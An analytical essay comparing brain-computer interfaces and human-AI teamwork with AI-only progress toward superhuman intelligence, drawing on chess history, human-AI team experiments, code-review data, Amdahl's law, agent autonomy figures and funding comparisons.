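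Most research does not depend on skilled hands, and Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts into the brain. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection still applies to that kind of knowledge. Someone who knows a theorem can recognise when it applies, see what follows from it and notice when a supposed proof has misused it. These abilities depend on connections to other things the person knows. An implant that only stored the text of a mathematics book would be little more useful than a phone with the same book on it.

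### A faster channel or more capacity to think

A faster channel has the same limit as Licklider's clerical help, since it leaves the time spent thinking unchanged. For example, if a researcher spent two hours of an eight-hour day exchanging information with her computer, an instantaneous link would make her only 1.33 times as fast. The computer would have to do some of the thinking to shorten the other six hours.

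Computers can examine many possibilities at once, which human thought seems unable to do. According to Zheng and Meister, even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time, and a player who could examine many at once would have a powerful advantage. A chess program can search millions of positions, but the player does not need a fast link to benefit. If there are 32 legal moves, identifying the best one takes only 5 bits, which a screen can show immediately. A fast link would be useful only if the person had to take part while the computer was still working out the answer.

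An idea of David Brin's, which Vinge paraphrases by calling the computer a "neo-neocortex", might seem to require a faster link. The neocortex is the folded outer layer of the human brain. It handles much of perception, language and planning, and constantly exchanges signals with the older structures beneath it. An artificial layer that worked in the same way would help to form thoughts instead of just answering questions.

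But Brin leaves the desires and goals to the organic brain. If goals were all the person contributed, a keyboard would be enough, because people can express most goals in a few sentences. The neo-neocortex belongs to the human-machine route only if the living brain also does part of the reasoning that makes the pair superhuman.

### How wide a true join might be

The brain's two hemispheres are a natural example of two thinking parts joined together. The corpus callosum, a band of roughly 200 million nerve fibres, connects them. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, which would give the whole band a capacity of about 2 billion bits per second, or 2,000 times Vinge's figure for a link through the optic nerve. The real capacity is probably lower, because many fibres carry overlapping signals.

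An implant with 1,000 electrodes has one for every 200,000 of these fibres. If the number of neurons that researchers can record kept doubling every seven years, it would take about 120 years to get from 1,000 to 200 million. A new technology could make progress faster, but a connection this wide would also have to send signals into the brain, which is harder than recording them.

Zheng and Meister's case against high-bandwidth links is limited because they measured only what a whole person perceives and does. Parts of the same brain may exchange information with each other much faster. If a computer worked with the brain as one hemisphere works with the other, it might need a very high-bandwidth link even though the person still made choices at 10 bits per second. Musk could then be right to want more bandwidth, though for a different reason from the one he gives.

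Yet a high-capacity connection does not guarantee a much more intelligent whole. Surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's hemispheres, in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. In later experiments, many could not name an object shown only to the right hemisphere, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech. But they could still hold conversations and reason, and their scores on intelligence tests generally changed little. These cases are only a loose guide to what a computer might add, because other connections between the hemispheres remained and both hemispheres had developed together for years before the operation. They suggest that intelligence depends more on what each part can do than on the capacity of the connection between them.

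### Growing the link along with the brain

The two hemispheres also work together because they developed together. An adult brain has no spare connections for a computer, and Vinge's embryo experiments were meant to get around this problem. The grid would connect the animal's growing brain to complex simulated neural structures. He did not expect this research to amplify intelligence in its first years, but he thought it might eventually produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities".

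Young brains adapt their wiring to the signals they receive. Zheng and Meister describe experiments in which scientists raised kittens surrounded by vertical stripes, and the kittens' visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. The orientations of the lines they saw spanned only about 40 degrees, instead of the usual 180. Zheng and Meister calculate that a brain that adapted perfectly would have learned only about 2 bits, or log₂(180/40). The experiments support Vinge's idea that a developing brain could adjust to an unusual input, but learning to share its thinking with a computer would require far more than adjusting to a simple pattern.

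Even if the method worked in animals, using it on people would mean operating on an embryo that could not consent and had no medical need for surgery. It would also be slow, since a child born with such a link in 2027 would not turn 20 until 2047. The electrodes would still be from the 2020s unless surgeons could replace them without destroying the connections the brain had grown around them.

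## People and AI systems working together through ordinary screens

People can pursue the human-machine route without better implants. Its strongest form at present is people working with AI through a keyboard and screen, where how well they direct and check the AI's work matters more than how fast information passes between them.

### Chess played by people with computers

In 1993, when chess programs could already beat almost everybody, Vinge asked how much work anyone had done on helping a person use that power to play even better. He thought that allowing teams of humans and computers into tournaments could help research on intelligence amplification, just as allowing computers in had helped AI research.

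In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played Veselin Topalov in a format he called Advanced Chess. Each player used a computer during the games. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers, but this match ended 3–3. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Grandmasters entered with powerful computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary PCs. They were unusually good at running their programs and choosing which positions to examine more deeply. Kasparov later concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine by using a better process.

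An essay in Discover used Advanced Chess as the model for what its author called the "Cybernetic Singularity". He argued that computers were better at tactics and people at strategy, and that much the same was true outside chess. Computers would calculate, analyse data and retrieve information, while people would supply abstraction and imagination. He compared computers to the left half of the brain and people to the right. People would keep adding better artificial "left-brain" abilities until nobody could tell where the human thinking ended and the computer's began.

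The author gave several reasons to expect this before an intelligence explosion among machines. Nobody would have to reproduce human imagination, which scientists barely understood. Interfaces would improve gradually, so no augmented person would get far ahead of the others. He also saw little point in building machines to do what people are naturally good at. That last argument was weak even then, because people are expensive to employ and take decades to train. The theory also depends on people and computers keeping their separate strengths, which didn't happen in chess.

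Chess programs kept improving after 2005, in strategy as well as tactics. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and grandmasters admired its long-term strategy, the part of the game the essay had assigned to people. As programs got stronger, a person who overruled one was increasingly likely to choose a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly every game now ends in a draw. People still choose which programs to run and which lines to explore, but their choices seldom change the result.

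A computer had beaten the world chess champion by 1997, but eight years later people could still improve on a computer's play by working with it. Chess supports the defence of Vinge's case in one respect, since a person and a machine together can stay ahead of the machine alone for years after it has passed the best human player. People could remain useful for longer in research than in chess, because research results take much longer to check than the result of a game.

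### What controlled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of experiments on many other tasks. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74 that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments and provided 370 comparisons.

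The researchers used Hedges' g to put different tasks on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of 0.5 means one group did better on average by half that spread.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, when the task was to choose from fixed options | −0.27 |
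| The same, when the task was to create something | +0.19 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the pair did worse than the better partner would have done alone. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although the difference in results between creative tasks and tasks that involved choosing was statistically significant.

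In one set of experiments from the collection, people tried to identify birds and spot fake hotel reviews, both alone and with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. They got 81 per cent of the birds right alone and 90 per cent with the AI. For the hotel reviews, they got 55 per cent right alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI did by itself.

The people judging hotel reviews may have known things the AI didn't. If they and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.27 × 0.45). For birds, the figure is about 95 per cent. The bird-watchers working with the AI got most of the way to that limit, while the review-readers working with it were less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when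 to trust the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

These experiments are dated, since they used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. They also tested a narrow range of partnerships. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the job between the partners in advance, too few to show whether that works better. Vaccaro and colleagues also had to leave out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone. This is a serious omission for the human-machine route, because the best evidence for it would be a pair that solved problems neither partner could solve alone.

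### More code and the same people to check it

Newer evidence comes from software companies, where people work with AI all day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

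The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that output rose 1.46-fold. Developers gained about 12 per cent when they started and more as they kept using the tools. The requests also got larger, so developers had not reached the target by splitting the same work into smaller requests.

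Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Requests that the company labelled as written by AI still took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

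The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, this measure would not reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain later. Developers also chose when to start using AI, and the company gave them unlimited access to it, so He and colleagues regard the gain as an upper bound for the industry.

Reviewers have responded to AI-written code in different ways. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-written code, but He and colleagues found no increase. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most requests that a person and an AI had written together without any explicit review. Changes from contributors with little previous stake in the code went through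 faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

When human attention ran short, people often let work through without checking it. The company in He and colleagues' study kept up its new pace mainly by letting code bypass human reviewers. If a company is under pressure to speed up a human-machine partnership, one obvious way to do it is to give the human less to do.

### How much of the gain reaches the finished product

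Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gain from AI coding tools beyond writing code to the later steps of making software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

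| What developers produced | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

A seventeenfold increase in code led to only 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

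Their explanation is that code and human effort are complements, so more of one does not easily make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where anything below 1 means that the two are poor substitutes. A simplified version of their model gives some idea of how strong this effect is. Let C be the amount of code and H the human effort at the next stage, with equal weights:

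output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the limit is finite whenever the human stage has some weight.

### The slow-step limit

A simpler formula gives the limit on speed. Suppose AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times faster, while people do the rest at their old pace. Then:

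speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The bottom of the fraction is the job's new time as a share of its original time. If AI does 90 per cent of the work 100 times faster, the human part still takes 0.1 of the original time and the AI's part takes 0.009. The total is 0.109, so the job goes about 9.2 times as fast. With an infinitely fast AI, it would go only 10 times as fast.

| Share of the work AI does (p) | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | If AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
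|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied the argument to computers with many processors in 1967. The same formula gives Licklider's maximum of 6.7 when p is 0.85. It also shows that AI working instantly would need to take over only about 23 per cent of the work to make releases 1.3 times as frequent, the increase Demirer and colleagues found. This suggests that the tools had removed only a modest part of the whole job, however much code they wrote.

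The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking adds another 10 per cent of the original time, the speed-up in the main example falls from 9.2 to 4.8. The formula also describes a single job done in steps. Somebody who supervises five agents on five separate projects can get more done in a week, but no single project goes faster. This matters for a runaway because each generation of AI has to be finished before it can help build the next.

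A tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and could easily let a human-machine pair outdo the best unaided people. But if people keep doing the same share of the work, the pair can't keep accelerating, because making the machines faster soon makes almost no difference. The maximum speed-up rises only when people hand over more of the work. Raising the machines' share from 90 to 99 per cent raises the maximum from tenfold to a hundredfold. At 100 per cent, human work no longer limits the speed-up, but the machines are then working alone.

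### How often agents still need a person

In the first part of *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI measured how much human help its research agents needed on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Over roughly the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced.

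In a second part, published in November, OpenAI reported how often agents succeeded on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours and from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours. These rates can't be combined with the September figure into a trend, because the September figure covers only tasks that succeeded. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

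Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Working alone, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, they also had trouble planning experiments, and work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a long time to fix.

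None of this shows how long the interventions took. A five-minute correction in a six-hour task is about 1.4 per cent of the work, and if that were the only human part, the ceiling on speedup would be 72 times. But an agent that needs the correction at midnight may wait until morning for it, so waiting for a person can delay a fast machine far more than the person's work does.

### When a person's judgement is worth the wait

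Whether to wait for a person depends on what a mistake would cost. Let c be the chance that the person catches a real mistake and L the time that the mistake would waste. Let w be the chance that the person wrongly rejects good work, M the time lost by doing so, and D the delay while everybody waits. The check saves time on average when:

c × L > D + w × M

Suppose an agent has planned a two-week training run, and a researcher needs a day to check the plan. She finds a fatal flaw in 10 per cent of such plans, which saves an average of 1.4 days per plan. She also wrongly rejects 2 per cent of plans, losing five days each time, or an average of 0.1 days per plan. The check saves 1.4 days and takes 1.1, so it is just worth doing. If the run took only a day, the check would save 0.1 days and still take 1.1, so it would be better to run the experiment without checking the plan.

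People therefore help most before a step that is expensive or hard to undo, when a mistake would not be found quickly, and least when a computer can test the answer in seconds. Their judgement also has to be good enough. The bird-watchers and the review-readers both had the final say, but the bird-watchers improved on the AI's answers by overruling it, while the review-readers made them worse.

As AI improves, agents make fewer mistakes for a person to catch, so c falls. They also work faster, so they lose more work each day they wait. Waiting for a researcher may therefore no longer be worthwhile, even if she is just as good as she was a year ago.

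### Removing the person, then the machine

A test for which route a result belongs to must check both whether the machine would do as well alone and whether the researcher would.

| Without the person | Without the machine | Where the result belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | Much worse | Human-machine route |
| As good or better | Much worse | Machine route |
| Much worse | As good or better | Unaided human work |

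The bird task counts as a partnership because accuracy falls from 90 per cent to 73 without the person and to 81 without the AI. Accuracy on the hotel reviews falls from 69 per cent to 55 without the AI but rises to 73 without the person, so that result is attributable to the AI. The amateurs' chess victory in 2005 was a partnership, but if the same pair used today's programs, removing the pair would probably not make the play worse.

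In a fair test, the remaining partner should get the time and money that the other one used. The test also has to outlast any plan the person made before leaving, since an agent may follow it for weeks. If work stops only because nobody is there to sign a form, the person was supplying permission rather than thinking.

Nobody has run this test on a whole AI laboratory, but OpenAI has asked its staff questions that come close to the second half. It asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. The survey covered 101 people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If a team with 60 per cent of its people and all its agents is as good as the full team without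 agents, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The trade was hypothetical, but this gain is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff claimed in their informal polls.

The best evidence for the first half of the test is where the ideas came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes interviews with the researchers behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November. Researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea for the earlier model. For the later one, some had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his idea only began to work well after Codex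 suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

Researchers may give themselves too much credit, but if their account is roughly right, OpenAI depends on its people for most of its new ideas and on its agents for much of its speed, so its recent models came from the human-machine route. The same is probably true of Anthropic, where METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed while people still supervised the research. One of the OpenAI researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

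## How much scientific and public attention each route receives

In 1993 Vinge observed that people who talk about creating superhuman intelligence are usually imagining an AI project. Networks and interfaces seemed mundane by comparison, and he thought most of their developers did not recognise their work as intelligence amplification (IA). In his 2010 talk, he seemed to say the opposite. He said that Singularity enthusiasts had concentrated on "human-centered possibilities" for twenty years.

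Both remarks can be true, because they concern different technologies and because the first is about people in general while the second is about a small group of enthusiasts. According to Vinge, these enthusiasts were interested in IA, uploading and virtual reality, which are dramatic changes that a person might hope to experience. Neither group had much reason to get excited about a better way of running a meeting over a network, the kind of project Vinge had recommended in 1993. He also said in 2010 that the paths to the Singularity involved hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of whom did not know they were taking part.

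Attention to the human-machine route is hard to measure because, unlike work on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), much of the work on helping people think with computers has no name to search for.

### Research papers and patents

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts about 102,000 English-language AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, growth of about 9 per cent a year. By 2024 AI made up 40.9 per cent of all computer science publications in OpenAlex, the database the institute uses. For the count, a program matches each paper's title and abstract against a list of 15,000 computer science topics.

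BCI research is far smaller. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific and Technological Developments in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, found 11,346 articles from 2015 to 2025 in another database, Web of Science, including 1,705 in 2025. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Global Trends in Research of Brain‐Computer Interfaces in Neuroscience*, searched the same database for "brain-computer interface", "brain-machine interface" and "direct neural interface", but kept only articles and reviews in its neuroscience category. Their count rose from 178 papers in 2014 to 282 in 2023, or about 5 per cent a year.

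There are roughly 150 or 860 AI papers for each BCI paper, depending on how BCI papers are counted. The wider count, which gives the ratio of 150, is better because much BCI research appears in engineering journals. But neither ratio compares work on the Singularity. Most AI papers are about particular applications and do little to bring strong AI closer. Wang and colleagues found that the main topics in BCI research were control of movement, communication for paralysed people, recovery from stroke, and the processing of signals recorded through the scalp. Hardly any of this research is meant to make a healthy person more intelligent.

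Brain-computer interface (BCI) patents have grown much faster than papers, from 49 granted in 2015 to 371 in 2025. China accounts for 960 of the 1,551 patents in the study and the United States for 251. Nearly all the Chinese patents apply only in China, and nine of the ten largest applicants are universities, so the increase may reflect academic incentives as much as products in development.

### Spending and investment

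The largest sums in AI go on data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the first quarter. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025 (Reuters, 2026). Merge Labs raised $252 million in January 2026, with OpenAI as the largest investor, according to MPost's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026). At their planned rate, the four companies would spend as much as Neuralink raised in about eight hours, and as much as Merge Labs raised in about three.

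That comparison is unfair. Capital spending is what a company pays in a year for buildings and equipment, and a good part of it supports ordinary cloud computing. A funding round has to last a start-up several years and may pay mostly for salaries and trials.

Private investment gives a fairer comparison. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI at $344.7 billion in 2025, more than twice the previous year's total. Rice's *Funding Outlook for Neurotech Startups Moves to Extremes* (2026) counts $2.06 billion in disclosed funding rounds for BCIs over two years, or about $1 billion a year. By these figures, AI receives more than 300 times as much private investment a year as BCIs.

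Neuralink accounts for 32 per cent of the BCI total, and the top five companies for 79 per cent. One of the five, Science Corporation, raised its $230 million mainly to sell a retinal implant for people who have lost their sight, as BioWorld (2026) reports, so this money is only partly for linking people to computers. In AI, 28 funding deals in 2025 were worth more than $1 billion each, while no BCI company has ever raised that much at once.

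Wider definitions of the field give different totals. Crunchbase News (2025) expected neuroscience start-ups to raise $1.4 billion in 2025, up from $896 million in 2024. In *2025 Neurotech Funding Snapshot*, Rao (2026) counted $4.8 billion across 140 deals in 2025 for neurotechnology as a whole. Even if all of that money went to the human-machine route, private investment in AI would still be about 70 times as large.

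Public research money is split more evenly. The American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The closest equivalent for BCIs is the BRAIN Initiative, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) programme that develops tools for studying the brain. It had $321 million that year.

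| What is counted | AI | Brain-computer interfaces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 258,000 (2024) | 1,705 (2025) | 150 to 1 |
| Private investment | $344.7 billion (2025) | About $1 billion a year | 330 to 1 |
| US public research | $3.3 billion (fiscal 2025) | $321 million (BRAIN Initiative, fiscal 2025) | 10 to 1 |

The last ratio is the roughest. The BRAIN Initiative funds much neuroscience unrelated to BCIs, while the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense also fund BCI research. Outside the US, China's main science foundation supported 2,081 of the papers in Wang and colleagues' study, nearly three times as many as the US health department. The AI figures also leave out some public money, including an estimated $184 billion that Chinese government funds put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

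The BRAIN Initiative's budget peaked at $680 million in 2023 and had fallen by more than half two years later, The Transmitter reports. Congress raised it to $429 million for 2026, according to the Society for Neuroscience (2026), but $195 million of that comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law whose funding for the programme ends in 2026. Unless Congress replaces that money, about $234 million will be left. Rice adds that NIH awarded 5,564 fewer grants in 2025 than in 2024, which makes it harder for small device companies to move from a working prototype to a first human trial. Neuralink can pay for its own trials, but a company with an unfashionable design may not survive long enough to test it.

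### What people say about brain chips

Surveys suggest that most people do not want a brain implant for enhancement, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In 2016 Pew Research Center asked Americans about a surgically implanted chip that would give people without a medical need "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". UPI (2016) reports that 66 per cent would not want the enhancement and 32 per cent would. Almost three quarters expected brain chips to increase inequality, because at first only the wealthy could get them.

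Pew returned to the subject in a survey of 10,260 American adults, published in March 2022. *AI and Human Enhancement* (Pew Research Center, 2022) found that Americans were generally negative about widespread use of chips to improve thinking, and that few wanted one themselves. But *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022), a Fortune article on the same survey, reported that six in ten would consider an implant if they could turn it on and off. Pew's summary is the safer guide to demand, since someone can find a switch reassuring and still not want the surgery.

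In a more recent international survey, YouGov's *Computer chip technology*, 20 per cent of respondents said they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain. In the United States, 76 per cent said they would not, as did 79 per cent in Britain, but only 65 per cent in Hong Kong and Singapore.

These surveys measure willingness, and most respondents were answering about a product that does not exist. The first superhuman pairing of a person and a computer would need only a few volunteers, so the surveys are more relevant to how quickly a market for healthy users could grow, and therefore to whether companies will invest in one.

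Usage figures give evidence of public attention to AI. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached about 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market release. It spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. The estimate for the United States is only 28.3 per cent, even though companies that build AI are based there.

### "The merge" in the press

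Journalists have given implants far more attention than the number of users would suggest. LIFE magazine put Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first participant, on its cover. In the accompanying story, *The Merge*, Vance calls him the closest thing we have to a cyborg and writes that while other people communicate with AI through chat windows, Arbaugh would have it fused into his brain. The implant gave Arbaugh control of a cursor, which he can use to open those chat windows, but not a direct connection to AI.

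*The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), an opinion piece in The Nation, is much more hostile. Torres cites a 2017 blog post in which Sam Altman argued that merging with machines was humanity's best chance of surviving superhuman AI. Altman has suggested that a merge might start with people becoming close friends with a chatbot, and has called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version". Torres objects that the owners of the technology would decide who could take part, and that the result might no longer be human.

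Together, the two articles use "the merge" to mean an implant, a friendship with a chatbot and a copied brain. Only the implant clearly couples a human with a machine, because an uploaded mind would leave the body behind and a friendship doesn't necessarily help anyone think. Counting stories about "the merge" would therefore be a poor way to measure interest in the human-machine route.

Press coverage also tends to follow announcements. Reuters reported a post in which Musk said Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026 and move to entirely automated surgery. By late November the company still could not sell the device.

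### Counting people at their screens

All these comparisons assign AI to the machine route and count only BCIs as the human-machine route, although a person solving a problem with a chatbot is also a human-machine pair. Roughly 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. If all of them count, the human-machine route includes about a seventh of the world's population, rather than just the few dozen people with Neuralink implants.

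Some investment in AI companies could also reasonably count as support for the human-machine route. In November 2025 Anysphere, whose AI assistant Cursor helps programmers write and edit code, raised $2.3 billion, more than all the BCI rounds Rice counted over two years. OpenAI's $6.5 billion purchase of io, a company founded to design new AI devices for consumers, could count in the same way.

The publication figures depend just as much on which papers are counted toward each route. If one AI paper in 100 were about helping people work better with computers, that would be about 2,600 papers a year, more than Wang and colleagues found on BCIs. The AI Index sorts papers by topic and does not record whether the aim is to assist people or replace them.

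Counting every ChatGPT user, however, would include too many people. Asking for a recipe doesn't bring someone closer to outdoing the best researchers, and someone who asks for a finished essay may do almost none of the thinking. Far fewer people do better research with AI than they or the AI could do alone, though they probably include many employees of AI companies.

In 2025, companies also seemed to use AI more to work with people than to replace them. Stanford HAI reports that 88 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI that year, but in nearly every business function, fewer than 10 per cent used AI agents. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so this may have changed.

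The same spending on chips can support either route. A data centre might help a biologist interpret an experiment during the day and run agents with no human partner at night.

### From attention to arrival

Funding helps most where it can ease the main limits on progress. For AI, one of those limits is computing power, which companies can buy. For implants, money can pay for more engineers and more simultaneous trials, but it cannot shorten a two-year follow-up. BCI research also takes a long time to reach products. Wang and colleagues found that an average of 8.8 years passed between the publication of a BCI paper and the grant of a patent that cited it, although part of that is the time it takes to get a patent. The difference in funding is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress on AI than on implants over the next few years.

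The attention AI receives is a weaker reason to expect strong AI before a superhuman pairing of human and computer, because spending on AI helps both. Yu and colleagues found that "deep learning", the use of large neural networks, had the sharpest rise of any keyword in papers on brain-computer interfaces. Merge Labs plans to use AI in its own research, and OpenAI has agreed to work with it on scientific models. People working at screens benefit even more directly, since they can use each new model as soon as it comes out.

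Investment may be only weak evidence of which route will come first, because investors are seeking profits. AI companies have customers now, while most implant makers are still running trials, so someone who expected a human-machine pair to come first could still sensibly put all their money into AI. Investors sometimes know things the public does not, but some of the best-informed people, including Altman and Musk, have backed both routes.

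Recent history is another reason for caution about treating investment as a forecast. According to Stanford HAI, total corporate investment in AI, including mergers and share sales, fell from $361 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out. It then rose to $582 billion in 2025, after investors had seen what the new models could do. Interest rates and share prices probably explain much of the fall, but investors as a group clearly did not see the breakthrough coming. Today's spending is largely a response to progress that benchmarks have already measured, so it adds little independent evidence about what will happen next.

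Vinge worried that people overlook progress that seems dull. He was right about ordinary interfaces, since hundreds of millions of people now think through problems with a machine and few would call this intelligence amplification. His point does not help the case for implants, which have had a magazine cover and some of the most famous backers in technology. In 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute added both brain-computer interfaces and generative AI to its list of critical technologies, according to the University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI’s 2025 Critical Technology Tracker*.

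However, a lack of attention doesn't mean that a route is advancing quickly. Many dull technologies improve slowly, and the machine route also includes unglamorous work, such as agents that monitor training runs inside AI companies. The public may well miss the human share of a joint result. If a researcher and an AI system together made the discovery that set off runaway progress, most headlines would probably credit the AI.

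## Who expects which route first, and on what grounds

Most people who have published a view on the order expect machines to become superhuman before humans with computer-linked minds do. Several of them are building or backing brain implants. They disagree more about whether the second route will follow, and whether anyone should try to make it happen sooner.

### Machines first

In 2014 Nick Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that he had no strong opinion about when human-level machines would arrive, and that nobody knew which path would produce them first. The paths he described included borrowing principles from the brain, working from pure mathematics, relying on brute computing power, and copying a particular brain into software.

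Bostrom was much firmer that people could not keep up with machines, because he thought a machine could ultimately process far more information than any enhanced cortex. The path he found most attractive still began with improving human biology, for example through genetic engineering, together with better institutions. He expected enhanced people to make faster progress in computer science, so machines would overtake them sooner. He thought this would probably be worth it, since more competent people would be overseeing the change.

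Bostrom's book of the same year treats AI as the most plausible route to superintelligence, partly because software is so easy to copy and edit, according to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). His point about the brain's other bottlenecks also gave him a reason to expect implants to come second. He called an implant that got round them all a "whole brain prosthesis", and pointed out that anyone able to build one could already build strong AI and run it without the surgery.

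Bostrom had made a case for early dates before this. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the computing power of the brain in two ways. The higher estimate multiplies the parts:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Bostrom's higher estimate of the human brain's computing power, after rounding, was 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower estimate, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with computer programs that do a similar job. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to imitate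 them.

The hardware forecast was good. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the lower figure by 2005, and IBM's Summit passed the higher one in 2018. The software forecast is harder to judge. Researchers made a breakthrough in image recognition with neural networks in 2012, but new discoveries about the brain contributed little to it. Engineers trained the networks by backpropagation, an error-correction method that Bostrom had described as biologically unrealistic and poor at scaling to large networks. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only been setting out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he gave it less than a 50 per cent chance.

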